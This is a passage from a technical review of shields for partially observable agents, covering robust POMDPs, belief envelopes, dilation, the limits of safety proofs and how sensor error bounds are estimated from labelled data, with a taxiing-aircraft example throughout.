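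If nature may choose q separately in each branch, it picks 0.1 in the first and 1/3 in the second, and the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 65½. If q must be the same in both, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ by choosing a in the second branch with probability 7/10 instead of 2/3. A low q still hurts the agent in the first branch but now helps it by the same amount in the second, so nature gains nothing by lowering q. The rewards differ by less than 2%, but that is enough to show that the two assumptions define different problems. The unknown probabilities here govern transitions, though Bovy and colleagues also show how to rewrite a model with uncertain observations in this form.

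They describe the two assumptions as ends of a scale, which they call stickiness, and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while changing wind makes that probability vary during the flight. Between these ends, some of nature's choices become permanent only after a particular event. For example, a city might move the monitors in its no-fly zones several times before settling on their positions, after which the drone's chance of being caught is constant. A camera could similarly have a scratched lens for the whole run and glare for part of it. The envelope update treats both camera problems as though they could change at every step.

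The order in which nature and the agent choose also matters. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which does well when an unknown probability is high and the other when it is low. If nature sees the action first, it sets the probability to 0.1 or 0.9, whichever is worse for that action, and the agent gets a reward of 30. If nature must choose first, its best choice is 0.5 and the agent gets 150. An envelope assumes that nature chooses second, because it finds the worst error rates separately for each history, and the history includes the agent's latest action.

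Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier papers on robust POMDPs and found that four use methods in which the probabilities may change, while two keep them fixed. In one of the four, Soroush Saghafian (2018) defines the problem with a fixed unknown model but solves it with a method that allows changes. Scarbro and Mangal's definition and method differ in the same way. The mismatch is safe because nature can always choose to keep the probabilities fixed, so allowing changes can only lower the guaranteed result. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, also let nature choose again at each step, and they note that a robust policy's worst-case performance is a lower bound on its actual performance. If that bound is too low, a shield will block actions unnecessarily.

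### What a box template leaves out

A box template records no relationships between states. For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to be in position A or B and points either left or right. It knows only that the probability of pointing left is the same in both positions and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the states are ordered A-left, A-right, B-left, B-right, the possible beliefs lie on a straight line from (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4).

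Every belief on this line gives position A a probability of exactly 0.5. The smallest box around the line allows each state any probability from 0.1 to 0.4, so it also contains (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), where position A has a probability of 0.2. An action that is safe only in A should score 0.5, but the shield scores it 0.2. The agent was uncertain only about its heading, but the box turns some of that uncertainty into uncertainty about its position.

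The loss can be much smaller and still change the decision. Suppose position A has a probability of exactly 0.9, with the same uncertainty about the heading. The two states in B can each have a probability of at most 0.08, so the box allows position B up to 0.16. The action scores 0.84 instead of 0.9, and a shield with a threshold of 0.85 blocks it even though it would pass under every possible belief.

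The shape of the latest box can distort an action's lowest score only if the action is allowed in at least two states and forbidden in at least two others. If an action is allowed in just one state, or forbidden in just one, its lowest score depends on a single bound that the box records. With two states, as in the sensor examples, the box is exact and all the width comes from the error rates.

The loss can persist through later updates. In the first version of the example, A has a probability of 0.5. If a sensor with exactly known rates, which reports the correct position 80% of the time, then reports A, the true score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The score from the box rises from 0.2 to only 0.5, because the update starts from beliefs that the agent could never have held.

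Scarbro and Mangal compare the box with sampled beliefs on the taxiing problem to see how loose it is. The example suggests a remedy that is more specific and takes less computation than the richer template shapes they mention. For each action, the shield could add one direction to the template, with a coefficient of 1 for every state where the action is allowed and 0 elsewhere. The lower bound in that direction is the score that the action test needs. On the taxiway, this would take three linear programmes per observation in addition to the 32 for the box. It would remove the error introduced when the shield fits a box to the newest set of beliefs. The envelope would also keep the new bounds, which would reduce the error carried forward from earlier steps.

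### When every possible reading widens the range

An observation can also widen the envelope whatever the sensor reports, even with two states, an exact starting belief and no approximation. Suppose the agent gives each state a probability of 0.5, and the probability of o is between 0.3 and 0.8 in each state. After o, the belief in state 1 can be anything from 0.3/1.1 = 0.27 to 0.8/1.1 = 0.73. After ō, it can be anything from 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 to 0.7/0.9 = 0.78.

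Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman called this dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). An observation dilates an event if every possible outcome of the observation strictly widens the range of probabilities for the event at both ends. They showed that dilation can happen only if the set contains a distribution under which the event and the observation are independent. In the example, any model with the same probability of o in both states gives such a distribution, since a report then carries no information about the state.

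With two states, a known starting belief and a separate interval for each state's rate, dilation occurs exactly when the two intervals overlap by more than a single point. The lowest belief after o is below the starting value if the smallest rate in state 1 is less than the largest in state 2. The highest belief is above the starting value if the largest rate in state 1 exceeds the smallest in state 2. The same conditions apply to ō. The earlier sensor can't cause dilation because its intervals, 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.4, don't overlap. Designers who measure a sensor on very few images will get wide intervals, which are more likely to overlap.

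This can make a shield block a good action. Suppose the starting belief in state 1 is exactly 0.9, the threshold is 0.85 and an action is safe only in state 1. The shield allows the action before the reading. With the overlapping intervals, the lowest belief is 0.77 after o and 0.72 after ō, so the shield blocks the action after either report. After five reports of o in a row, the lowest belief is 0.06. A single belief that used the midpoint rate of 0.55 in both states would stay at 0.9.

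With any single sensor, at most one of the two reports can lower the belief, because the beliefs after o and ō, weighted by how often each report occurs, must average to the starting belief. The figure of 0.77 comes from a sensor that reports o with probability 0.3 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. If that sensor reported ō instead, the belief would rise to 0.97. The figure of 0.72 comes from a sensor with the two probabilities swapped. The agent doesn't know which sensor it has, so it allows for a lower belief after either report.

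Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect. In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), Roger White imagines a fair coin and a claim that could be true or false for all you know. Someone who knows which it is writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting the true one on heads. You see the coin land with the claim facing up. If you treat your ignorance as a range of probabilities, your belief in heads widens from exactly one half to that whole range, and the same would have happened if the negation had landed face up. White finds this absurd, since you know the coin is fair and could have predicted the change before the toss.

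James Joyce replied in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that the wider range is the right response, because what you saw is relevant to whether the coin landed heads, but you don't know whether it makes heads more or less likely. On this view, staying at one half would treat that evidence as irrelevant.

The right choice for a shield depends largely on what its designers want to guarantee. If an action must be safe enough given everything the agent has observed, Joyce's view fits, because o really is a warning for one of the permitted sensors, and an agent with that sensor would be wrong to act on a 0.9 probability that the action is safe. If the designers care only about the average over all readings, refusing the action gains them nothing, because an agent that took it whatever the sensor reported would be safe nine times in ten under every permitted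 model. Similarly, Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern show in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that an agent with a set of probabilities can sometimes do better by ignoring information.

### Rejecting a plan that was best at the start

Dilation also leads to an objection about planning. Suppose the starting belief is still 0.9 and the two overlapping intervals are unchanged. Acting gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while waiting gives 0.8 in either state. The agent will see one reading and then choose whether to act or wait.

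Before the reading, the agent can compare four plans by their worst expected reward. The best is to act whatever the sensor reports, which earns 0.9 under every permitted model because the action doesn't depend on the reading. Always waiting earns 0.8, acting only after o earns at least 0.79, and acting only after ō earns at least 0.78.

When the reading arrives, the agent updates every belief separately and looks at the worst one. In the worst case, acting is now worth 0.77 after o and 0.72 after ō. Both are below the 0.8 it gets from waiting, so it waits either way. Its own plan would have earned an expected 0.9 under every model it considered possible, and it has learned nothing that it hadn't already allowed for. It would have given up as much as 0.1 in value to switch off its sensor. Critics of worst-case reasoning take this as a sign that the updating, the decision rule or both are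 flawed.

The simplest solution is to take the worst case once, over the whole policy, and then carry it out. Robust POMDPs already define the optimal reward this way. Bovy and colleagues take the policy whose expected reward over the full run is highest against nature's most harmful response. In this example, such a planner would choose to act and keep to that choice after the reading. The drawback is that the agent must follow a plan it would no longer choose given its current set of beliefs.

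In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead require the initial set of probabilities to contain every combination of a permitted probability for the reading and a permitted belief after each reading. They also call such a set rectangular. This requirement removes the reversal by making the agent equally pessimistic at the start. In the example, the reading o has a probability of at least 0.3, so the enlarged set includes a distribution in which state 1 has probability 0.3 × 0.77 + 0.7 × 0.72, or about 0.74. The agent would then choose to wait from the beginning. Its choices are consistent, but it must allow for a starting probability of 0.74 even though it knows the correct figure is 0.9. Separate intervals for each state don't make a set rectangular in this sense, because the agent learns the reading and not the state.

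Another approach is to replace the worst-case rule with Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under at least one belief in the set. Acting remains permissible after either reading, because some beliefs still put state 1 above 0.95. Waiting is permissible too, so the agent no longer has to abandon its plan, but it doesn't have to keep it either. E-admissibility would make a poor shield, because a filter that allowed any action favoured by at least one belief in the envelope would let through the actions that an envelope is supposed to stop.

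Scarbro and Mangal's shield can interrupt a plan, though it doesn't choose between plans. It tests each action against the beliefs possible at that moment, without considering whether the action belongs to a policy whose risk over all readings is acceptable. If a controller learned to act in this situation, the shield would block the action after either report, and if no other action passed the test, the run would end as stuck.

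## What the safety proofs guarantee and what they assume

For agents that can't observe their state directly, shields that track only the belief support give the strongest guarantees. Such a shield can reduce the probability of failure to zero for runs of any length, but it may have to block almost every action. A belief envelope lets the agent do more, but it only bounds the probability of failure, and the bound that Scarbro and Mangal prove gets weaker with every step.

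### Which states are still possible

A support-based shield stores the set B of states that the agent could be in. After action a and observation o, it replaces B with a new set:

B′ = all states s′ such that Z(o|s′) > 0 and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B

This is the Bayes update, except that it treats all positive probabilities alike. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) illustrates it with a robot on slippery ground. When the robot moves east, it travels one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. If it might be in the second or third cell of the top row, moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth. The fifth cell contains an obstacle, so the shield blocks the move, however likely it is that the robot is in the second cell.

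A shield must look more than one step ahead, because a harmless move can lead to a situation with no safe way out. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) therefore computes a winning region in advance. A belief support is winning if some policy starting from it reaches a bad state with probability zero and a goal state with probability one, and a winning region is a set of winning supports. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it lies in the region.

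The region can consist of supports because all beliefs with the same support share the same verdict. To see why, fix a policy that chooses actions from the history of actions and observations. Starting from belief b, its probability of reaching a bad state is

Σₛ b(s) · f(s)

where f(s) is the probability of reaching a bad state from s. No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when f(s) is zero in every state with b(s) > 0. The size of b(s) makes no difference as long as it is positive. The same argument applies to the probability of never reaching the goal.

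Any subset of a winning support is therefore also winning. But the union of two winning supports can be losing if no single policy wins from both. This is why the plane in the outermost left band could get stuck. It can stay safe whether it points left or right, but only if the agent knows which way it points.

This is also why a support-based shield needs only a list of the possible transitions. Carr and colleagues show that if the agent only has to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never occur, since these only add dangers to guard against. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the list must be exact, because an invented transition could add a route to the goal that doesn't exist.

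Planning ahead also keeps the agent from getting stuck. In a deadlock-free region, every support has at least one action whose possible successors all lie in the region. That is enough if the agent only has to avoid bad states. If it must also reach a goal, the region must be productive, meaning that each support has a path to the goal inside the region. Junges and colleagues prove that an agent confined to such a region reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

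### Learning behind a support-based shield

Carr and colleagues tested such shields on agents that learn by trial and error, in six grid worlds with hidden states. They counted the episodes in which an agent broke the safety rule, both during 5,000 training episodes and after training. The table gives averages over the six grid worlds for REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
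|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the shield and the simulator used the same model. They show that the software works, but not that designers of a real robot would list every possible transition. The last row is more informative because it shows that an agent kept most of its safe behaviour as its shield was gradually removed, even though theorems no longer covered it.

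The shields also helped the agents learn, since an agent that doesn't crash has more chances to find the goal. In a maze of traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it never crashed and reached the exit after about 47 steps. However, a guarantee of eventual success with probability one doesn't ensure success within the 100 steps of an episode. In another problem, where the agent has to get past a faster robot, a shielded agent moving at random reached the goal in only 8% of episodes.

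### Dividing up an exponential problem

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. Deciding whether a given belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case.

Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to search for simple winning policies and then build on the ones it finds, which avoids listing the supports. In one small maze, cheese lies at the end of the middle corridor and traps lie at the ends of the two outer ones, and all three corridors look the same from inside. An agent in an outer corridor must first go north and later, when it enters the middle corridor and sees the same view, go south. No rule based on the current view alone can do both. But once the solver has found a winning rule for the top corners of the maze, it can treat those corners as goals, and going north from the outer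 corridors then wins. The method handles models with billions of supports. The region it finds may not be the largest one. If so, the guarantee still holds, but the shield blocks more than it needs to.

Dividing the model also reduces the computation. Sheng and colleagues split a grid of 36 cells into four rooms. The whole grid has about 69 billion possible supports. The first room has only 8,191, counting its nine cells and the four cells outside it that the robot can reach in one move. The method starts with the room that contains the goal and works backwards. If the robot can win from a cell just inside the next room, that cell counts as a goal for the room before it.

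*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) develops this into a method for agents that learn. The method includes in each part of the model the states that the agent could enter on leaving that part, and treats those states as final, so a computer can work on the parts in parallel. The parts have to share information about the support, because the agent may not know which part it is in. The paper reports safe agents in environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle.

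These guarantees require the belief's complete support, meaning every state to which the belief assigns nonzero probability. Sheng and colleagues use a planner that represents a belief by a sample of possible states, and they warn that the sample may miss an unsafe one. If an unsafe state has probability 0.0001, a sample of 1,000 states misses it about 90% of the time.

### A probability of 0.49 and a probability of 0.0001

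Scarbro and Mangal object that support-based reasoning treats a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001. In the example with two positions and a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the probability of B is 1 in 6,562 after four reports of A in a row, but support-based reasoning still blocks an action that is disastrous in B. Designers may want this if the disaster is severe enough, but it can leave no allowed action for a plane that has to steer one way or the other on every step.

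The problem is worse when a sensor can give any report in any state. Then Z(o|s′) > 0 always holds, so no observation ever removes a state from the support. The camera therefore has no effect on what the shield allows, which depends only on the agent's starting position and actions.

A support-based shield therefore works best when some mistakes are impossible, but test images can't prove that a mistake is impossible. Across 2,101 images in the data of Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet never reported "right" for a plane that pointed left. If a designer enters zero for this mistake in the table, the shield can rule out "left" whenever the report is "right". But if the mistake happens once in 10,000 images, the shield will sometimes rule out the true state, and its guarantee no longer holds.

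### What one allowed action guarantees

An envelope shield uses the probability of each state, so its guarantee is also a probability. Scarbro and Mangal first show that the envelope always contains the correct belief, the one that follows from the true error rates. The first envelope contains the starting belief, and every update keeps the correct belief inside the envelope as long as the true rates lie within their bounds.

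Now suppose the shield allows action a after the history hₜ. The lowest score of a over the envelope is then at least β. The correct belief is in the envelope, so its score is also at least β. That score is the true probability, given the history, that a is on the perfect-perception shield's list for the current state:

Pr[a ∈ Ω(sₜ) | hₜ] ≥ β

With β = 0.95, the action is acceptable at least 95% of the times the agent has this history. The result holds for any list Ω and any shape of envelope, as long as the envelope contains every compatible belief.

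### From one action to a whole run

To guarantee safety over a whole run, the designers need a set C of safe states and a number γ. From any state in C, every action on the list Ω must lead to a state in C with probability at least γ.

Such a set can be a probabilistically controlled invariant set, in which every state has a policy that keeps the run inside the set for N steps with probability at least ε. The first action of that policy must then also stay inside with probability at least ε, so if γ is no higher than ε, every safe state has at least one acceptable action. In all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test problems, γ is 1, so an acceptable action never takes the agent out of C.

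Suppose a run starts in C. At each step, the chosen action is acceptable with probability at least β, and an acceptable action keeps the state in C with probability at least γ. The probability of surviving one step is then at least βγ, and multiplying over H steps gives

Pr[the run stays in C for H steps] ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

The first theorem requires the true error rates to lie inside the intervals, which designers who learn the intervals from data can't know for certain. The full statement of the second theorem therefore has one probability inside another:

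Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs [the run stays in C for H steps] ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ

The outer probability, the data confidence λ, concerns the labelled images, which the designers collect before the agent moves. If many teams each collected their own images and built intervals from them, at least a fraction λ of the teams would have intervals that contain every true rate. The value of λ comes from standard confidence intervals for proportions. The inner probability concerns the randomness in the agent's movements and the sensor's reports once the intervals are fixed.

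λ and the inner bound should stay separate. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the inner bound is 0.99. A run chosen at random, from a team chosen at random, then stays safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. But if an airline installs one team's shield in a hundred planes, all of them depend on the same intervals. If those intervals are wrong, the theorem gives no bound for any of the planes.

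### What has to be true

The transition probabilities must be exact, because the belief update and γ both depend on them. A real aircraft's position varies continuously, so the grid of 15 states is an approximation. Scarbro and Mangal point out that existing methods can bound the grid's error, and that designers could include this error in γ or in the choice of C. They don't work this out for any example.

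The proofs assume that the true error rates lie inside the intervals at every step. The rates can change from step to step, because the envelope update allows for this. Errors can also depend on one another, provided that the probability of each report, given the true state and everything that has happened so far, stays within its bounds. A low sun that makes the same mistake almost certain in one picture after another would violate the assumption.

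The starting belief must give no probability at all to states outside C. A plane that is probably on the taxiway doesn't qualify.

The controller must have no information about the state beyond what the shield has. Scarbro and Mangal's model meets this condition because the controller receives only the sensor's reports. A controller that also used the raw camera image could behave differently in situations that the shield cannot distinguish. It might choose an action mainly in the 5% of cases where that action is unacceptable, and the true probability that the action is acceptable would then be far below the score.

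Finally, the shield must always allow at least one action. The theorem assumes that the agent chooses every action from the shield's list, so it doesn't cover the case where the list is empty. If the agent can stop safely, as a plane on a quiet taxiway probably can, designers can count a stuck run as one that stays in C, and the bound still holds. A cart balancing a pole can't stop safely. A support-based shield with a deadlock-free region always has an action to allow, but the envelope method has no planning step to ensure this.

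### Runs that leave the safe set and come back

One step in the proof of the second theorem needs an assumption that Scarbro and Mangal don't state. The examples and corrections below are not in their paper.

To multiply the probabilities of surviving each step, the proof needs the probability that an action is acceptable given that the run has been safe so far. The first theorem instead gives the probability given the history of actions and observations. The two probabilities can differ because one can't always tell from the history whether the run has been safe.

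Suppose β is 0.95, and the agent's belief gives probability 0.95 to a state outside C, where one action leads back into C, and 0.05 to a state inside C, where the same action leads out. Scarbro and Mangal's rule lists an action for any state, even one outside C, if the action leads into C with probability at least γ. The action is therefore on the list for the outside state, so its score is 0.95 and the shield allows it. But if the run has been safe so far, the agent must be in the inside state, where the action is certain to take it out of C, so the probability that the proof takes to be at least 0.95 is zero.

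This can make the theorem false. Suppose an agent starts in one of 20 safe states, numbered 1 to 20, with equal probability, and its sensor gives the same reading everywhere. It has 20 numbered actions, each of which takes it out of C from the state with the same number and has no effect in any other safe state. Once the agent is outside, any action brings it back to a different safe state, where nothing further can go wrong. The agent takes the 20 actions in order. Each action is unacceptable in only one of the 20 equally likely cases, so it scores 0.95 and the shield allows it. Yet every run leaves C exactly once, so the probability of staying in C for 20 steps is zero, while the theorem's lower bound is 0.36.

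The theorem holds if a run that leaves C can never return. No action outside C then leads into C, so the list for every outside state is empty. Only states inside C contribute to an action's score, and an agent in C has been safe throughout the run. Discarding the unsafe part of the belief and normalising the rest cannot lower the score, so the probability required for the proof is at least β. On the taxiway, the plane cannot leave the failure state, so the theorem applies if C contains every other state. If designers choose a smaller C, for example to keep the plane away from the edge, the plane could leave C and come back.

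For problems where a return is possible, a simpler argument gives a weaker bound. Suppose γ is 1. A run can then leave C only when the agent takes an unacceptable action, which happens with probability at most 1 − β at each step. Adding up these probabilities gives

Pr[the run stays in C for H steps] ≥ 1 − H(1 − β)

In the example with 20 states, this bound is zero, which is exactly right.

### How quickly the bound falls

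The table gives both bounds for γ = 1, with the additive bound set to zero where the formula would make it negative.

| Threshold β | No return, 20 steps | No return, 100 steps | Return possible, 20 steps | Return possible, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

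A threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe over the 20 steps of the taxiing problem. A 99% guarantee requires a β of about 0.9995. At such strict thresholds, whether a run can return to C hardly matters, because the two bounds are almost equal.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every action scores exactly β and that every unacceptable action leads straight out of C. In Scarbro and Mangal's simulations, the agents avoided failure more often than the bound guarantees, but a regulator who wants a proven figure can't rely on those results.

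The decay also depends on whether the agent finds out that it has survived. Suppose failure is permanent and the agent can't detect it. Any probability the belief assigns to the failure state then stays there, and no action is acceptable in that state. The shield therefore allows an action only while the probability that the run has already failed is at most 1 − β. After any allowed action, the run is safe with probability at least βγ, however long it has lasted. The 5% allowance covers the whole run, and once it is used up, the shield blocks every action that would add to the risk.

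If an agent can instead see that it hasn't failed, its belief in the failure state returns to zero after each step, so the next action may carry a new 5% risk. A plane would presumably detect that it had rolled onto the grass, so (βγ)ᴴ is the relevant bound for the taxiway.

Designers could instead set one allowance for the whole run. If γ is 1 and failure is permanent, the shield could keep a running product of each action's lowest score and allow a new action only if the product stays at or above 0.99. The run would then be safe with probability at least 0.99, by the same chain of multiplications. An agent could take one action with a score of 0.99 if all its others scored 1, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.9995 would block that action. However, an agent that used up its allowance early would be more likely to get stuck later. Scarbro and Mangal use a fixed β.

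### Why certainty leads back to possible states

A stricter threshold makes the agent wait for more evidence. In the earlier example, where the sensor is right between 70% and 90% of the time, the envelope shield at β = 0.85 allows the action after three reports of A in a row. At β = 0.9995, it needs nine in a row, which is nearly half of a 20-step run.

At β = 1, the shield allows an action only if no belief in the envelope gives any probability to a state where Ω forbids it. The test therefore depends only on whether such states are possible. If γ is also 1, this removes the decay, since (βγ)ᴴ is 1 for any number of steps. But it brings back the weakness of support-based shields, because an observation can rule out a state only if the upper bound on the observation's probability in that state is zero. Scarbro and Mangal compute their bounds from a finite number of images, with a formula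 whose upper limits are always above zero, even for mistakes that never occurred in the data. With those bounds and β = 1, no report from the camera can make the shield allow an action that it would otherwise block.

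## What labelled sensor data can establish

An envelope shield's guarantees depend on interval bounds, which designers set by counting the network's mistakes on labelled images. Bounds set this way can account for the uncertainty from having too few images, but not for conditions missing from the images or mistakes that repeat during a run.

### From counts to an interval

Scarbro and Mangal compute an interval for each entry of the perception model with a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the designers have n images of a true state, and the network reports o for k of them. The upper bound is the rate at which the network would give k or fewer such reports with a probability of only α/2. The lower bound is the rate at which it would give k or more with the same small probability. In formulas, these are

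Z⁻ = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

Z⁺ = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

where BetaInv(q; a, b) is the point below which a fraction q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies. If k is zero the lower bound is 0, and if k equals n the upper bound is 1. Whatever the true rate is, the interval misses it with probability at most α. With α at 0.05, 10 wrong reports in 100 images give an interval from 4.9% to 17.6%, and 100 in 1,000 give one from 8.2% to 12.0%.

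The Wilson interval, a more common formula, is usually narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval, but Scarbro and Mangal reject it because it can miss the true rate more often than its stated level allows. This can happen when errors are rare. For one error in 100 images, the Wilson interval starts at 0.177%. If the true rate is 0.17%, any sample of 100 images with at least one error therefore gives an interval that misses it, which happens about 16% of the time instead of the stated 5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for one error starts at 0.025% and contains the true rate.

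### One confidence for the whole table

The safety theorem needs every entry of the table to lie inside its interval. Scarbro and Mangal's taxiway model has 16 states and 16 possible reports, so its table has 256 entries and 256 chances of a miss. The probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. If αₛₒ is the permitted probability of a miss for state s and report o, the data confidence is therefore

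λ = 1 − Σₛ Σₒ αₛₒ

Designers who want λ = 0.95 can divide 0.05 equally among the entries, about 0.0002 each. The interval for 10 wrong reports in 100 images then widens from 4.9–17.6% to about 2.3–25.4%.

Scarbro and Mangal point out that the union bound is pessimistic because errors in the entries of one row are correlated. With two possible reports, for example, the interval for one report is a mirror image of the interval for the other, so either both contain their true rates or neither does. The union bound counts that single miss twice. They also give a formula for independent misses, which multiplies the probabilities that each interval contains its true rate. It would help very little here, raising each entry's share of the risk only from 0.000195 to 0.000200.

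The shares don't have to be equal. Designers could give 0.04 to the mistake that matters most and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other 255 entries. If that mistake doesn't occur in 100 images, its upper bound is 3.8% instead of 8.8%, while the bound for any other unseen mistake rises to 10.3%. They would have to choose the shares before looking at the counts, because otherwise they could pick the division that makes the results look best.

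Scarbro and Mangal use α = 0.05 in their main experiments but report no value of λ. In their derivation, α is the total for the table, but in the experiments they call it the significance level that controls the width of the intervals. This suggests that each entry has its own 0.05, though they don't say so. If it does, the sum is 256 × 0.05 = 12.8, and the union bound gives no positive λ. The probability that every interval is right could still be substantial, since an interval for a mistake that never happens can't be wrong, and many entries may be like that. But there would be no proven figure for that table's data confidence to use in the theorem.

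The simulations can't supply one either, because they draw the sensor's true error rates from inside the intervals. The intervals are synthetic in two of the four test problems, so λ has no meaning there.

### A mistake that never appears in the data

For a report that never occurred in n images of a state, the upper bound has a simple form. A network with error rate z makes no such mistake in n images with probability (1 − z)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α/2 gives

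Z⁺ = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

| Images of the state | Upper bound, α = 0.05 for this entry alone | Upper bound, 0.05 shared over 256 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.92% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.092% |

Covering the whole table makes the bound about two and a half times as large, which designers can offset with about two and a half times as many images. They need 919 images of each state to bring the bound for an unseen mistake below 1% at λ = 0.95, and about 9,230 to bring it below 0.1%.

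The bound stays above zero for any number of labelled images, so no report ever rules out a state. Suppose two of the 16 states are A and B, and the network classified all 100 images of each correctly. In a table of plain fractions, the report A would have zero probability in B, so an agent that started with equal beliefs in the two states would be certain of A after one report of A. With the shared bounds, the report A has a probability of at least 0.912 in A and at most 0.088 in B. The lowest belief in A is then 0.912 after one such report and 0.991 after two, and it never reaches 1.

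The TaxiNet counts for heading allow a much tighter bound. Splitting 0.05 across the nine entries of the heading table gives an upper bound of 0.28% for the one mistake that never occurred, reporting "right" for a plane pointing left. The full grid needs separate counts for each combination of heading and distance, which leaves about 740 images per position if the 11,108 images are evenly spread. They may well be uneven, because a plane that taxis competently spends little time at the edge of the taxiway, so images could be scarce where mistakes are most dangerous. If a state has no images, the interval for every entry in its row is 0 to 1.

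The count n must also be a number of independent trials. Suppose 100 images of a state come from ten short video clips, and the ten frames in each clip are nearly identical. The network then classifies each clip entirely right or entirely wrong, so the designers have only ten independent trials. If no error occurs, the upper bound for a single entry should be 31%, not 3.6%. The Clopper–Pearson formula uses only the two counts, so it doesn't correct for this.

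### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee from labelled data, but without estimating error rates. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible states large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Scarbro and colleagues used it for an earlier shield, which allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

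The designers set aside labelled images that the network didn't train on. They score how badly the network did on each image, for example as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the true state. With 99 images, they take the 95th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

If the new image is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability at least 0.95. When it is, the set contains the true state. This 95% guarantee does not depend on how good the network is or how its errors are distributed, but a poor network produces larger sets.

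"Of the same kind" here means that the images must be exchangeable, so that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of the whole collection. This requirement is weaker than independent draws from one source. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack without replacement are exchangeable, even though each card affects the chances of the next.

A moving agent can violate this assumption, because its actions determine which images come next. The 95% coverage is an average over the mix of states in the calibration images. If 95% of those images show a plane near the centreline, the sets could be wrong for every other position and still reach 95% coverage. A controller that brings the plane to the edge more often would then get wrong sets more often.

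The heading counts show the size of the effect for the simplest possible set, which contains only the heading that TaxiNet reports. This set contains the true heading for 70% of the test images, in which about 18% of the planes point right. With the same network and the same error rates for each true heading, the figure would fall to 58% for a controller that kept the plane pointing right 80% of the time, with the rest split evenly between straight and left.

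Calibrating on images from the controlled agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new images change the cutoff, the cutoff changes which actions the shield allows, and those actions change the images. Scarbro and colleagues want their coverage guarantee to hold for the distribution that the shielded agent itself produces under its worst policy, which an ordinary calibration set doesn't represent. Designers could instead compute a separate cutoff for each true state. If a state always produces the same mix of images, whichever controller reached it, each cutoff would keep its 95% coverage under any controller. The rows of a perception model have the same protection, and this approach also requires enough images of every state.

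*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) updates the calibration while the agent moves. The agent is a robot that predicts pedestrians' paths in order to avoid them. It draws a circle around each predicted position, with a radius taken from its last 30 prediction errors. After a miss, when a pedestrian ends up outside the circle, the algorithm adjusts its setting towards larger circles by 19 times as much as it adjusts towards smaller ones after a success. The adjustments balance when 5% of predictions are misses, so the method can follow a change in how people walk.

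The 5% is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to what happens in a run of 20 steps. The method also requires feedback after each step on whether it was right, and Sheng and colleagues assume that the robot sees the pedestrians' current positions exactly. A taxiing plane has to estimate its own position and gets no such feedback about it.

### More time in bad states, or more errors in every state

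Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways the data can differ from what the agent encounters. In a control-based shift, a different controller visits the states in different proportions. In a deployment shift, the error rates within a state differ from those in the table. The separate rows of the perception model account for the first shift, and the intervals are meant to cover the second.

The intervals cover only part of the second kind. They allow for estimates that are off because the designers had a limited number of images, but λ does not account for a sensor that behaves differently from how it did in the data, for example in fog that the data never included.

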